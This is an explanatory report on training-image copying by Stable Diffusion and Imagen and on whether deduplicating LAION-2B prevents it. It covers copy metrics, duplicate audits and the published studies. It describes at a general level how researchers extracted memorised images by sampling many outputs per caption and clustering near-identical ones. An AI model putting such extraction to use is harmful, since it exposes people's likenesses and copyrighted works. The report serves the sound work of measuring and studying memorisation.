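# Copying of training images by Stable Diffusion and similar models after duplicates are removed

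## How text-to-image models are trained and when an output counts as a copy

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images, mostly from the public web. Researchers have studied Stable Diffusion more closely than most such models because its developers released it for public download in 2022 and outsiders can look up the images it was trained on.

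Most images that text-to-image models produce are new, but occasionally one closely matches a particular training image, sometimes almost pixel for pixel. This is called replication, or copying, and it matters to the people who own the originals and to the people who appear in them. The first studies found that the copied images tended to be ones that occurred many times in the training data. This suggested deduplication, which means removing the repeats before training, as a remedy. This report examines whether deduplication ends copying.

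To judge whether a model copies its training images, we need to understand how training works and decide what counts as a copy. Researchers disagree about the definition. Replication means outputting a copy of a training image, while memorisation is the state of a trained model that makes replicating a particular image possible. A model may have memorised a photograph but never output it because nobody types the right prompt.

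### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) still describes diffusion models and their flow-based relatives as the dominant image generators. The standard recipe for diffusion models comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

Training repeats one small exercise a great many times. The program takes an image $x_0$ from the dataset and picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (Ho and his co-authors used $T = 1000$). It draws random noise $\epsilon$, one number from a bell curve for every pixel value, and mixes the two:

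$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. By step 1,000 the image enters the mixture with a weight of about 0.006, so practically nothing of it remains. The network then receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared error of that prediction:

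$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over images, noise draws and steps.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise $z$:

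$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

In this formula, $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$. $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise, which is zero at the final step. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, so researchers treat it as a sign of memorisation when many starting points lead to the same one.

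The loss has no term for copying. It is averaged over entries in the dataset, so an image with a hundred entries counts a hundred times, and fitting that image well lowers the loss by that much more. It was therefore natural to suspect that repetition leads to copying, even though a network that minimised this loss perfectly would return training images whether or not they were repeated.

### Captions, compression and guidance

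Stable Diffusion follows *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which saves computing by running this process on compressed images instead of pixels. The first step is to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks made up of an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array $z$ and a decoder that expands it again. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 array (16,384 numbers). The model adds and removes noise in this "latent" space, and the decoder turns the finished array into a picture. The compression loses some detail, so even a perfectly memorised image comes back with slightly different pixels, and any test for copying has to allow for this difference.

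The caption enters through a text encoder, which turns the words into a series of vectors. Inside the denoising network, a mechanism by the name of cross-attention computes a query $Q$ for each position in the image, compares it with a key $K$ for each piece of the text, and uses the result to weight the information $V$ that the text supplies:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

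where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. With a caption $y$ and a text encoder $\tau$, the loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the rest of the model. Stable Diffusion 1 instead uses a fixed text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to give matching images and texts similar lists of numbers. In both cases the caption is part of the training example, because the network learns to find the noise in a picture given its caption. Repeating a picture with the same caption therefore trains the network differently from repeating it with a new caption each time.

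Last comes classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program now and then swaps the caption for an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a caption $c$ and without. During generation it makes both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

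At $w = 0$ this is the ordinary captioned prediction. A larger $w$ amplifies the difference the caption makes. Many papers, including *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), write the same formula as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t))$, where $s = 1 + w$. The sample code for Stable Diffusion 1 sets $s$ to 7.5, which strongly amplifies that difference.

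Ho and Salimans present guidance as a trade-off that improves individual pictures but reduces variety. The loss of variety matters for copying because, if a caption has become tied to one memorised picture, guiding the model towards that caption may well lead it to reproduce that picture.

### LAION-5B and the training of Stable Diffusion 1

The images came from LAION-5B, a public dataset by the non-profit group LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) built it from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They collected images with alt-text, the short description a web page stores for screen readers or for when a picture fails to load, and used that text as the caption. They removed very small files, captions under five characters and some redundant images. Then they used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28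 (0.26 for other languages). That step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

The remaining 5.85 billion pairs consisted of 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify, often because they were product or place names. The English part is called LAION-2B. The dataset contains links, captions and scores but no image files, so two entries with different links may well lead to the same picture. Schuhmann and colleagues called the dataset unfinished and strongly recommended using it only for academic research.

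CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' own documentation, gives the training stages. Each step used 2,048 images, which makes it possible to work out how many images the model processed in all. The path to version 1.4, the one that most copying studies examine, looked like this:

| Stage | Training data | Steps | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, first part | LAION-2B, at 256 × 256 pixels | 237,000 | about 485 million |
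| Version 1.1, second part | 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B, at 512 × 512 | 194,000 | about 397 million |
| Version 1.2 | "Improved aesthetics" subset of LAION-2B | 515,000 | about 1,055 million |
| Version 1.4 | "Aesthetics v2 5+" subset | 225,000 | about 461 million |

The "aesthetic" subsets contain images that another model predicted people would find attractive. For version 1.2, the developers also required images to be originally at least 512 × 512 pixels and have a low estimated chance of a watermark. When training version 1.4, they dropped 10% of the captions to prepare the model for guidance.

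An image that is in the dataset once was not necessarily seen once during training. The first stage processed only enough images to cover about a fifth of LAION-2B, so an image with a single entry had roughly a one in five chance of appearing at all, while an image with a hundred entries would have appeared about twenty times. In the high-resolution stage, the average image appeared more than twice. The figure for the last stage is uncertain because published sizes for the subset differ. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues) gives 600 million images, which means less than one pass, while *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives 160 million for the model's training set, which would mean nearly three.

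CompVis took no extra steps to deduplicate the data, and reported some memorisation of images that occur in it repeatedly.

### Copying as a distance between pixels

The strictest of the definitions comes from Nasr and colleagues. They call a training image $x$ extractable if some efficient procedure, one that does not get $x$ itself as an input, can make the model output an image $\hat{x}$ that lies within a small distance of $x$. The distance is the typical difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

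$$\ell_2(x,\hat{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}$$

with $d$ here the number of pixel values. For Stable Diffusion they set the limit at 0.15. As a point of reference, saving a picture as a JPEG of medium quality shifts it by about 0.02. Their best-known example, a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz that the model reproduced from her name alone, lies 0.031 from the original.

Their definition of memorisation adds a count, $k$. An extractable image is memorised at level $k$ if at most $k$ training images lie within a set distance of it, which they tightened to 0.1 for this definition. The count matters for deduplication because an image with a very low $k$ had hardly any repeats to remove, so removing them would have done little to stop the model from reproducing it.

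Weaker traces of training are much more common than extractable copies. With models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the same team identified 71% of training images by their unusually low loss, while wrongly flagging 1% of images not used in training. They could extract only about 2.5% of the collection.

The pixel test leaves out recognisable likenesses that don't closely match any training image. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produces a completely recognisable portrait, but Nasr and colleagues found that even the four closest training photographs were at distances above 0.3, twice the limit. The portrait is therefore not a copy under this test. That seems right for a question about copying, though, as the team acknowledge, it will not reassure anyone who worries about a model producing their likeness.

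A pixel-by-pixel comparison can also miss images that should count as copies, because a mirrored or slightly shifted copy can be far from its original by that measure. Stable Diffusion was trained on random square crops of non-square images, so a checker has to slide the output across the original to find where it fits. In the search of Stable Diffusion, 94 images met the 0.15 limit, and checking by eye brought the total number of near-copies to 109.

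The test also produces false matches, mostly on plain pictures. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.05 returned almost only blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble each other even without copying. One output was 0.06 from its nearest training image but just as close to many other pictures of sky, while a real copy was 0.07 from its nearest match and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. Nasr and colleagues therefore switched to a relative distance for CIFAR-10, which divides the distance to the candidate by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. Grey backgrounds caused similar false matches when they compared Stable Diffusion's outputs with one another, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance of the worst-matching tile.

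### The SSCD score

Much of the other work on copying uses a score from a neural network instead. One such network is SSCD, which Pizzi, Roy and colleagues described in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They developed it at Meta for content moderation, where a platform needs to recognise a banned image after somebody has cropped it or pasted text over it. SSCD turns an image into a list of 512 numbers. The score for two images is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

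The network learns from pairs of altered images. Each training batch contains two versions of every picture, which the program has flipped, cropped, blurred or recoloured at random, sometimes with added text or emoji. For two versions $a$ and $b$ of one original, the basic loss is

$$L(a,b) = \log\Big(\sum_{c \ne a} e^{S(a,c)}\Big) - S(a,b)$$

where $S(a,b)$ is their similarity, rescaled by a constant, and $c$ runs over all the other images in the batch, $b$ among them. The loss shrinks as the two versions become more similar to each other than to everything else. A second term pushes each image away from its nearest neighbour from a different original, so that two photographs of, say, different dogs should end up well apart. The result tolerates many of the edits that defeat a pixel comparison.

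Somepalli and colleagues applied SSCD to diffusion models and used a broader definition of copying than the extraction test does. They say an output replicates a training image if an object in its foreground or background, such as a sofa, appears identically in that image apart from minor alterations. They compared ten detectors on ten datasets. In one test, they cut an object or background out of one picture and pasted it into another. SSCD scored 67 out of 100 at ranking the true sources first, while the next best detector scored 46 and a version of CLIP scored 20.

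They noticed significant copying among outputs that scored above 0.5, which has become the usual threshold for a likely copy, though it is a low one. Aubin and colleagues, who used SSCD to remove near-duplicates from their dataset, adopted 0.75. They describe this as the threshold recommended in the SSCD paper, at which 90% of flagged pairs on the benchmark were true copies. When they checked pairs from their dataset, those above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while those below were related but visibly distinct.

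Part of the gap is reasonable because a dataset cleaner compares whole images, while an output that shares only a sofa with a training photograph will tend to score lower than a full copy. A limit of 0.75 would probably miss many of these partial copies, and a limit of 0.5 catches more of them but raises more false alarms. False alarms may also make up a larger share of flagged images in practice than in the benchmark, because one in five of the benchmark's query images was a true copy, and copies seem to be much rarer among model outputs.

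Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, also found that some outputs with plain textures scored highly only because there was so little in them. Text is another weak point because SSCD learns to ignore words pasted over an image. Aubin and colleagues report that two bar charts with the same design but completely different data scored 0.92, and two quotation cards with the same portrait but different words scored 0.91. This makes the score hard to use for template copies, which reproduce a layout that many training images share. Pizzi and colleagues warn that separate photographs of one landmark may also be scored as copies.

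SSCD can also miss a copied fragment that fills only a small part of a picture. This is hard to avoid because SSCD represents each image with a single list of numbers. For example, an output that combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another cannot be very close to both unless the two photographs are also fairly close to each other, and they may have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues tested a method that compares images piece by piece for this reason, but chose SSCD for Stable Diffusion because it was much faster across millions of images. SSCD's designers intended it to produce a shortlist for a closer second check, which studies omit when they base a copying rate on the score alone.

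Somepalli and colleagues compare models using a "dataset similarity score". They match each output with its nearest training image and report the 95th percentile of the SSCD scores, the value that only 5% of outputs exceed. They don't use an average because a few copies among many ordinary pictures would barely change it. They also compute how similar the training images are to each other, since a model trained on near-identical pictures will score highly without copying any one of them.

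### Rates, shares and counts

Even when researchers agree on a test, they report different measures of copying. One is the share of outputs that are copies, which is what a user would want to know. Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 captions from 9,000 LAION images, and about 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5. In the 2023 study, they gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 100,000 prompts from real users, and about 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5.

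Version 2.1 was trained on at least partly deduplicated data, but the drop cannot be attributed to deduplication because the two studies used different prompts and searched different numbers of training images for matches. The first searched 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, and the second searched around 400 million, roughly 40%. Both must have missed copies of images outside the sets they searched. In the first study, for example, the model reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not among the 12 million images.

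Another measure is the share of training images that can be extracted from a model. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 1,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Google's Imagen and succeeded with 23, or 2.3%. That rate applies only to those 1,000 images and is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would get a copy or of how many less duplicated images could be extracted.

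Another measure is the raw number of copies a search found, such as the 94 from Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 outputs for each, 175 million in total. The 94 are distinct training images, and the method flagged a candidate only when at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical, so the number of copied outputs was at least ten times higher. Dividing 94 by 175 million, which gives about one in 1.9 million, therefore understates the copying rate. The Decoder's *AI image models generate duplicates from training material* made a similar mistake with Imagen, reporting the 23 copies as 23 out of 500,000 generated images, which makes the figure look 500 times smaller.

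The number of copies found also depends on which images researchers test. The search of Stable Diffusion started with the most duplicated training images because the model was most likely to reproduce them. Testing the same images on a model trained on deduplicated data would show whether it still reproduces them, but not how many images that were never duplicated it can reproduce.

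## Duplicate images in LAION-2B and what was removed before training

Removing duplicates can only end copying if the developers find them. Webster et al. (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, estimated that about 700 million of the dataset's images, roughly a third, are duplicates. That estimate depends on how alike two images must be to count as duplicates. The developers of Stable Diffusion seem to have used narrower definitions, and nobody has published exactly what they removed for version 2.

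### The estimate of 700 million

Webster and colleagues used CLIP embeddings, lists of numbers that place images with similar content close together. LAION had already published one for every image, so the team didn't have to download two billion pictures. LAION also offered a search index for finding each image's nearest neighbours, but with the index on disk each query took 50 to 100 milliseconds. Running the queries one after another for the whole dataset would have taken at least three and a half years.

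The team compressed the embeddings to make the search faster. A small neural network shortened each one to 128 numbers, from 1,024 in the larger of the two CLIP versions they used. The program then sorted the shortened embeddings into 65,536 groups, so that a query only had to search the nearest groups. It stored each embedding as the centre of its group plus a correction. It cut the correction into a few pieces and replaced each piece with the closest of 256 standard values, so that each piece took up one byte. With four pieces per image, the corrections for all of LAION-2B fit into about nine gigabytes. The deduplication took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

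Compression also distorts the distances. If $q(y)$ is the compressed version of image $y$, the index returns

$$d(x,y) = \lVert x - q(y) \rVert$$

which is usually above zero even when an image is compared with itself. A fixed cut-off worked poorly because the size of this error differs between groups. However, identical images have the same compressed version and therefore lie at the same distance from the query. The team counted $y$ as a duplicate of $x$ if

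$$\frac{|d(x,x) - d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)} < 0.01$$

In words, the distance to $y$ has to be within 1% of the distance between $x$ and its own compressed version.

Three runs with different settings found 625, 640 and 682 million duplicates. The largest count is 29% of the dataset, and the headline figure of 700 million rounds it up. To estimate precision, the share of flagged images that really are duplicates, the team checked 100,000 random flagged images against the uncompressed embeddings. They used a cautious threshold that they had inspected by eye, and 91% or 92% passed. The compressed search therefore agrees well with a full CLIP comparison, but the team had not yet compared the images themselves to test whether CLIP is right.

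The search missed an unknown number of duplicates. Webster and colleagues wanted to find many duplicates quickly with decent precision, not to list them all. In a separate test on 10,000 images, the uncompressed embeddings marked about 9,000 as near-duplicates. Almost any method would have high precision on such a sample, and the team concluded that theirs must miss some duplicates across the whole dataset. The true number of near-duplicates could therefore be well above 700 million, even though around 9% of the flagged images failed the check.

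*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023), published two months later, reports that about 500 million of the duplicates are byte-for-byte identical files. This number is firmer because it involves no judgement about similarity. The simplest check of file contents would have removed these files, which make up roughly three quarters of the duplicates in the audit. The remaining 180 million or so differ at least slightly from their counterparts.

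Some images in LAION-2B are repeated far more than others. Somepalli and colleagues searched eight million consecutive entries, where links from similar websites appear together, and grouped images with SSCD scores above 0.7 into clusters. About 50 clusters had at least 250 members, and together they held around 45,000 images. Some contained the placeholder pictures that websites show when an image is missing. Others contained similar bar graphs or line charts, which may not all have been duplicates because SSCD is poor at distinguishing charts with different data. Webster and colleagues found a picture with more than 5,000 copies. Stable Diffusion 1.1 would have processed such a picture about a thousand times in its first training stage alone.

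*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) gives 700 million as the number of duplicates in LAION-5B, but the audit that produced this estimate covered only the English part of the dataset.

### Tests of sameness

Dataset builders use five main tests to decide whether two images are the same. The tests differ in which duplicates they detect and how much work they take.

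| Test | Catches | Misses | Distinct images it may remove | Cost for two billion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same web address | The same link listed twice | The same picture at another address | Very few | Very low, with no downloads |
| Same file hash | Identical files | Files that a website has resized or saved again | Practically none | Downloading every image |
| Perceptual hash | Recompressed or resized copies | Flips, crops and colour changes | Some, if the match is loose | Downloading and decoding every image |
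| CLIP similarity | Many edited copies | Copies whose edits move the embedding too far | Different pictures of the same subject | Days on one machine if embeddings already exist |
| SSCD | Most crops, flips and colour changes | Small copied fragments | Charts, text cards and photographs from one series | Downloads, a neural network pass and a large search |

Schuhmann and colleagues at LAION applied the first test themselves, removing repeated addresses with a Bloom filter, a compact record of items already seen. Such a filter catches every repeat but occasionally rejects a new item. If it worked as described, the 500 million identical files in LAION-2B all have different addresses, as one would expect when, for example, many newspapers publish the same press photograph or many shops use the same product picture.

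A file hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, solves that problem. Webster used MD5, a common choice. Hashing takes little compute, but it requires downloading the images first. LAION's tool downloaded 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine, so LAION-2B would take about 19 days, or less with more machines. However, changing even one byte of a file changes its hash. Gokaslan (2024) points out in *CommonCanvas* that a hash stops matching when a website re-encodes the picture.

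Perceptual hashes tolerate that kind of change. The version that Aubin and colleagues used turns only the broadest patterns of light and dark into a string of bits. The more bits differ between two strings, the less alike the pictures are. Recompressing or resizing a picture hardly affects these patterns, but flipping or cropping it does. Aubin and colleagues found that a flipped or cropped copy can differ from its original in as many bits as an unrelated image does, so no cut-off reliably separates such copies from unrelated images.

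Aubin and colleagues removed 21.6 million images from a pool of about 141 million for their own dataset by matching addresses and perceptual hashes. They then used SSCD to remove another 5.2 million. Matching addresses and hashes, which takes less computation than SSCD, therefore found about four fifths of the duplicates they removed. The proportion could be different for LAION-2B as a whole, because they had already dropped small and unattractive pictures from their largest sources.

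CLIP similarity is convenient to use on LAION-2B because the embeddings already exist. LAION took a week on 32 high-end graphics processors (GPUs) to compute them for all of LAION-5B. However, two different photographs of one subject can have very similar embeddings, because the same words would describe both. A loose CLIP test removes many images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) treats images as near-duplicates if their CLIP distance is below 0.05, and its deduplicated version of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, has only about 200 million images. Webster notes that removing around half of LAION-400M in this way kept or improved the accuracy of CLIP models trained on the rest. But CLIP models don't generate pictures, so this is weak evidence of what an image generator would lose.

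SSCD is the best suited of the five to finding edited copies, but it needs a new pass over every image. Aubin and colleagues used 2–3% of their 175,000 GPU-hours on deduplication, or about 3,500 to 5,000 hours, and LAION-2B has more than sixteen times as many images as their pool. Searching for duplicates is a further obstacle because LAION-2B's images form more than two billion billion pairs. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which introduces an image generator, describes a common shortcut. Its developers sorted images into 16,000 clusters by their SSCD features, looked for duplicates only within each cluster, and removed about 20% of their candidates. This shortcut never compares copies that fall into different clusters.

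### Strict and loose thresholds

Perceptual hashes, CLIP and SSCD all give a degree of similarity, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which two images count as duplicates. In practice, no threshold separates all copies from all distinct images, because their scores overlap. A heavily cropped copy and its original may score lower than two separate photographs of one person in the same pose. A threshold low enough to catch the cropped copy will then also remove one of the photographs.

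In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) inspected pairs of images at different SSCD similarity scores while building a dataset from 110.6 million freely licensed images. Many pairs scoring above 0.90 were distinct images that differed in pose, viewpoint or composition, and some pairs between 0.95 and 0.9625 were also visibly different. Aubin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75.

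Part of the disagreement probably comes from the images. Almost 88% of the GPIC pool came from Flickr, where photographers often upload several shots from one burst. The rest comes from different aims. Somebody short of licensed material can use both of two shots taken a second apart, but somebody worried about copying may prefer to treat them as one image.

To keep distinct images, Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose two strict rules. When a pair scored above 0.9625, they removed the lower-resolution image. They also linked all pairs above 0.90 and, wherever at least five images were connected, kept only one. This left 101.3 million images. The second rule targets large groups of repeats, which matter most for copying, but it can also group distinct images, because the first image may resemble the second and the second the third while the first and third have much less in common.

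To choose a threshold without processing the whole pool several times, they first deduplicated six subsets of between 108,000 and 3.4 million images. The number of removals followed a power law,

$$D(N) = A N^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $A$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each threshold. At 0.95 the formula predicted 9.6 million removals from the full pool, and lower thresholds would have removed more than the team could accept.

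Fitting a curve was necessary because small samples miss many duplicates. If an image occurs twice in a dataset, a random 1% sample that includes one copy has only about a 1% chance of also including the other. A developer who finds few repeats in a small sample of LAION-2B could therefore badly underestimate how many there are in the full dataset. Somepalli and colleagues partly avoided this problem by searching a consecutive slice, where large clusters of duplicates are more likely to stay together.

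### What the developers removed for each version

According to the Stable Diffusion 1 model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, CompVis used no filter beyond LAION's own. CompVis therefore trained versions 1.1 to 1.4 on a dataset with hundreds of millions of identical files, although the later training stages used subsets that may have had different duplication rates.

The official documents for version 2 don't establish whether duplicates were removed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* (November 2022) describes the training data as an "aesthetic" subset of LAION-5B, filtered to remove adult content. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* adds that the developers trained the model from scratch on images with an aesthetic score of at least 4.5. For version 2.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, they continued training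 for 220,000 steps on the same dataset with a much looser adult-content filter. The release notes, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), also describe the looser filter. None of these documents mentions deduplication when describing the training data.

Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, wrote on Twitter in November 2022 that for version 2.0 "we flatten distribution of latents with dedupe etc". This is evidence that the company did deduplicate its training data, but he did not say how it was done or how much was removed. He was explaining why users should also list what they did not want in a picture. Somepalli and colleagues, who cite the post, call the training data deduplicated in some places and "at least partially" deduplicated in another, which is the safer reading.

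Webster writes that the developers of version 2.0 used a perceptual hash to find duplicates before training, but he does not say which hash or how close a match had to be. Stability AI researchers later tested deduplication by retraining models, and their baseline was a version 2.1 model trained on data with only exact duplicates removed. This baseline may have shared only its design with the released version 2.1, because the researchers also say that they trained small models specially for the test.

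*MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) instead describes version 2 as trained on LAION-5B after duplicates were removed based on their web addresses. It cites LAION's announcement of the dataset, but the step described there took place when LAION built LAION-5B. That step also applied to the data for version 1, so it cannot account for the difference between the two versions.

The other accounts can be reconciled if Stability AI removed only images whose perceptual hashes matched completely. One person could reasonably call this perceptual hashing and another the removal of exact duplicates. Aubin and colleagues likewise combine perceptual hashing with exact address matching in the first stage of their process and leave near-duplicates to SSCD. This explanation of what happened at Stability AI is only a guess.

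Stability AI therefore very likely removed some duplicates for version 2.0 in addition to LAION's own filtering, and these were likely identical or almost identical files. None of the accounts mentions a search with CLIP or SSCD. Many cropped, flipped or recoloured copies probably stayed in the data, as did pictures that share a layout but differ in one region. Webster and colleagues published their list of duplicates only in 2023, too late for version 2.0 or 2.1. Version 2.1 used a looser adult-content filter, which let in images that version 2.0 had not been trained on, and it is unclear whether anyone had deduplicated those.

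Researchers have found copies of training images in the outputs of Stable Diffusion 2, which shows that copying survived a partial removal of duplicates. We don't know how thorough that removal was, so this is a weaker result than if copying had survived a careful one. We also can't attribute the difference between versions 1 and 2 to deduplication alone, because Stability AI also changed the text encoder, the selection of images and the adult-content filter.

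### The 2024 re-release

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in two editions. LAION (2024) describes both as strict subsets of the original, with about 1.1% of the samples removed from the first and about 3.0% from the second for safety reasons.

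LAION did not add a deduplication step, so the re-release can have changed the amount of duplication only slightly. By LAION's figures, the stricter edition removed about 61 million samples from the English part. Even if all of them were duplicates, more than half a billion of the duplicates found in the audit would remain. LAION had computed MD5 hashes for the original images in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It used these hashes to find illegal images, and could fairly easily have used them to find and remove identical files too.

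## Copies found in Stable Diffusion 1 and Imagen

Somepalli and colleagues released a search for copied images in December 2022, and Nasr and colleagues released another in January 2023. Both teams found that the copied images tended to occur many times in the training data, and duplicates became the main suspected cause of copying. Neither team measured how often Stable Diffusion copies ordinary images that occur once, though Nasr and colleagues extracted three images from Imagen that had no duplicates.

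### Outputs that matched a different image

Somepalli and colleagues had some reason to expect little copying from a model with so much training data. They had tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, by generating 1,000 images for each of 100 categories. No output scored above 0.65 on SSCD, and the closest pairs were only similar pictures of the same kind of thing, such as peacocks or bananas.

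Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some of its training images. Of its outputs for 9,000 LAION captions, 1.88% had a similarity score above 0.5. None of the outputs matched the image its caption came from, so the copies were of other training images.

The model may tie a memorised image to a few words rather than to one complete caption. When researchers added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to descriptions of wall art, about 20% of the outputs contained one particular sofa from the training data. When they shortened a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* until only "painting" and "wave" were left, the outputs still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. When they used the caption of a photograph of Rosie Huntington-Whiteley at a 2015 Oscar party, the output reused the background of a photograph from the 2017 party.

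A random caption usually belongs to an image the model has not memorised, but it may share a phrase with the caption of a memorised image. Some captions also describe their images so badly that the model could hardly have used them to reproduce those images.

These phrases make the 1.88% rate hard to apply to ordinary use. LAION captions may contain more of them than typical prompts do, which would raise the rate. Somepalli and colleagues point out that there is no standard sample of typical prompts to correct for this, and that experienced users also rely on stock phrases such as "35mm" or an artist's name.

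To examine the role of duplicates, the researchers counted how many each image had in the training data, treating two images as duplicates if their SSCD score was above 0.95. A random training image had 11.6 duplicates on average. They were surprised to find that the closest match to a typical output had only 3.1. However, training images that matched an output with a score above 0.5 had 34.1 on average.

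The low figure of 3.1 probably comes from the way the images were chosen. In a random draw, a picture with 100 entries is 100 times as likely to come up as a picture with one. A search for the nearest match doesn't have this bias, since all the copies of a picture are about equally close to the output. It is therefore fairer to compare copied images with 11.6, the average we would expect if the model copied pictures in proportion to their number of entries. Their average of 34.1 is about three times that, which suggests that repetition raises the chance of copying more than proportionally.

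That average covers only about 19 matches, though, if 1.88% of the 1,000 outputs in this comparison scored above 0.5. One or two pictures with hundreds of duplicates could account for most of the average, and some of the other matches may have had no duplicates.

### A search that started from duplicates

Nasr and colleagues looked for near-exact copies of whole images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared CLIP embeddings to find the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, because comparing all 160 million pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing. They then generated 500 outputs for each caption, using a rougher sampling method that was about ten times faster.

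The team manually set the minimum of ten nearly identical outputs to limit false positives. They ranked the groups that met this minimum by how similar their images were, then compared them with the training images.

The ranking could pick out 50 memorised images with no false alarms, or all the memorised images the team found with fewer false alarms than true copies. Someone with the captions and access to the model could therefore find copies without seeing the originals.

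The pixel test confirmed 94 copies, and the team found another 13 by looking through the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye, for a total of 107. The preprint gives the total as 109, but the version Nasr and colleagues published in August 2023 gives 107.

Recognisable people were the main subject of 58% of the extracted images. Another 17% showed products for sale, 14% were logos or posters, and most of the rest were other art or graphics. Many websites reuse these kinds of pictures. About 35% of the images carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use, and 61% had no explicit notice but may still have been under copyright.

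The true number of extractable images is probably higher, even among the 350,000. If the model reproduces an image in 1% of its outputs, 500 attempts will yield about five copies, and the chance of getting at least ten is only about 3%. The method also requires similarity across the whole picture, so it would not detect a copied sofa in an otherwise new room.

### Why the search could not clear unrepeated images

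Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though 100 copies are still less than one in a million of its 160 million images. Nasr and colleagues concluded that duplication is a major factor in extraction.

But they had only tested heavily duplicated images, so nearly everything they extracted was bound to be heavily duplicated. They acknowledge this and say that the result overstates how much an image must be duplicated before it can be extracted. The 350,000 images were about 0.2% of the training set, and the search doesn't show whether any of the other 99.8% can be extracted.

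Even a low rate among those images could mean many copies. The team extracted 107 of 350,000 images, or about one in 3,300. If the rate for the remaining images were a hundred times lower, about 490 of them would be extractable. Nobody knows whether the rate is that high, but this search could not have ruled it out.

The team also did not measure how the risk rises with the number of duplicates. They plotted the duplicate counts for the images they extracted, but we would also need the counts for the images they failed to extract. For example, if 10,000 of the tested images had 1,000 duplicates each and the model copied 20 of those images, the risk at that level would be 0.2%.

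The researchers started with duplicated images on the assumption that these are "orders of magnitude" more likely to be memorised. The two papers they cite for this are about language models, which generate text. Starting with duplicates was a sensible way to save computing, and the results fit the assumption but did not test it independently.

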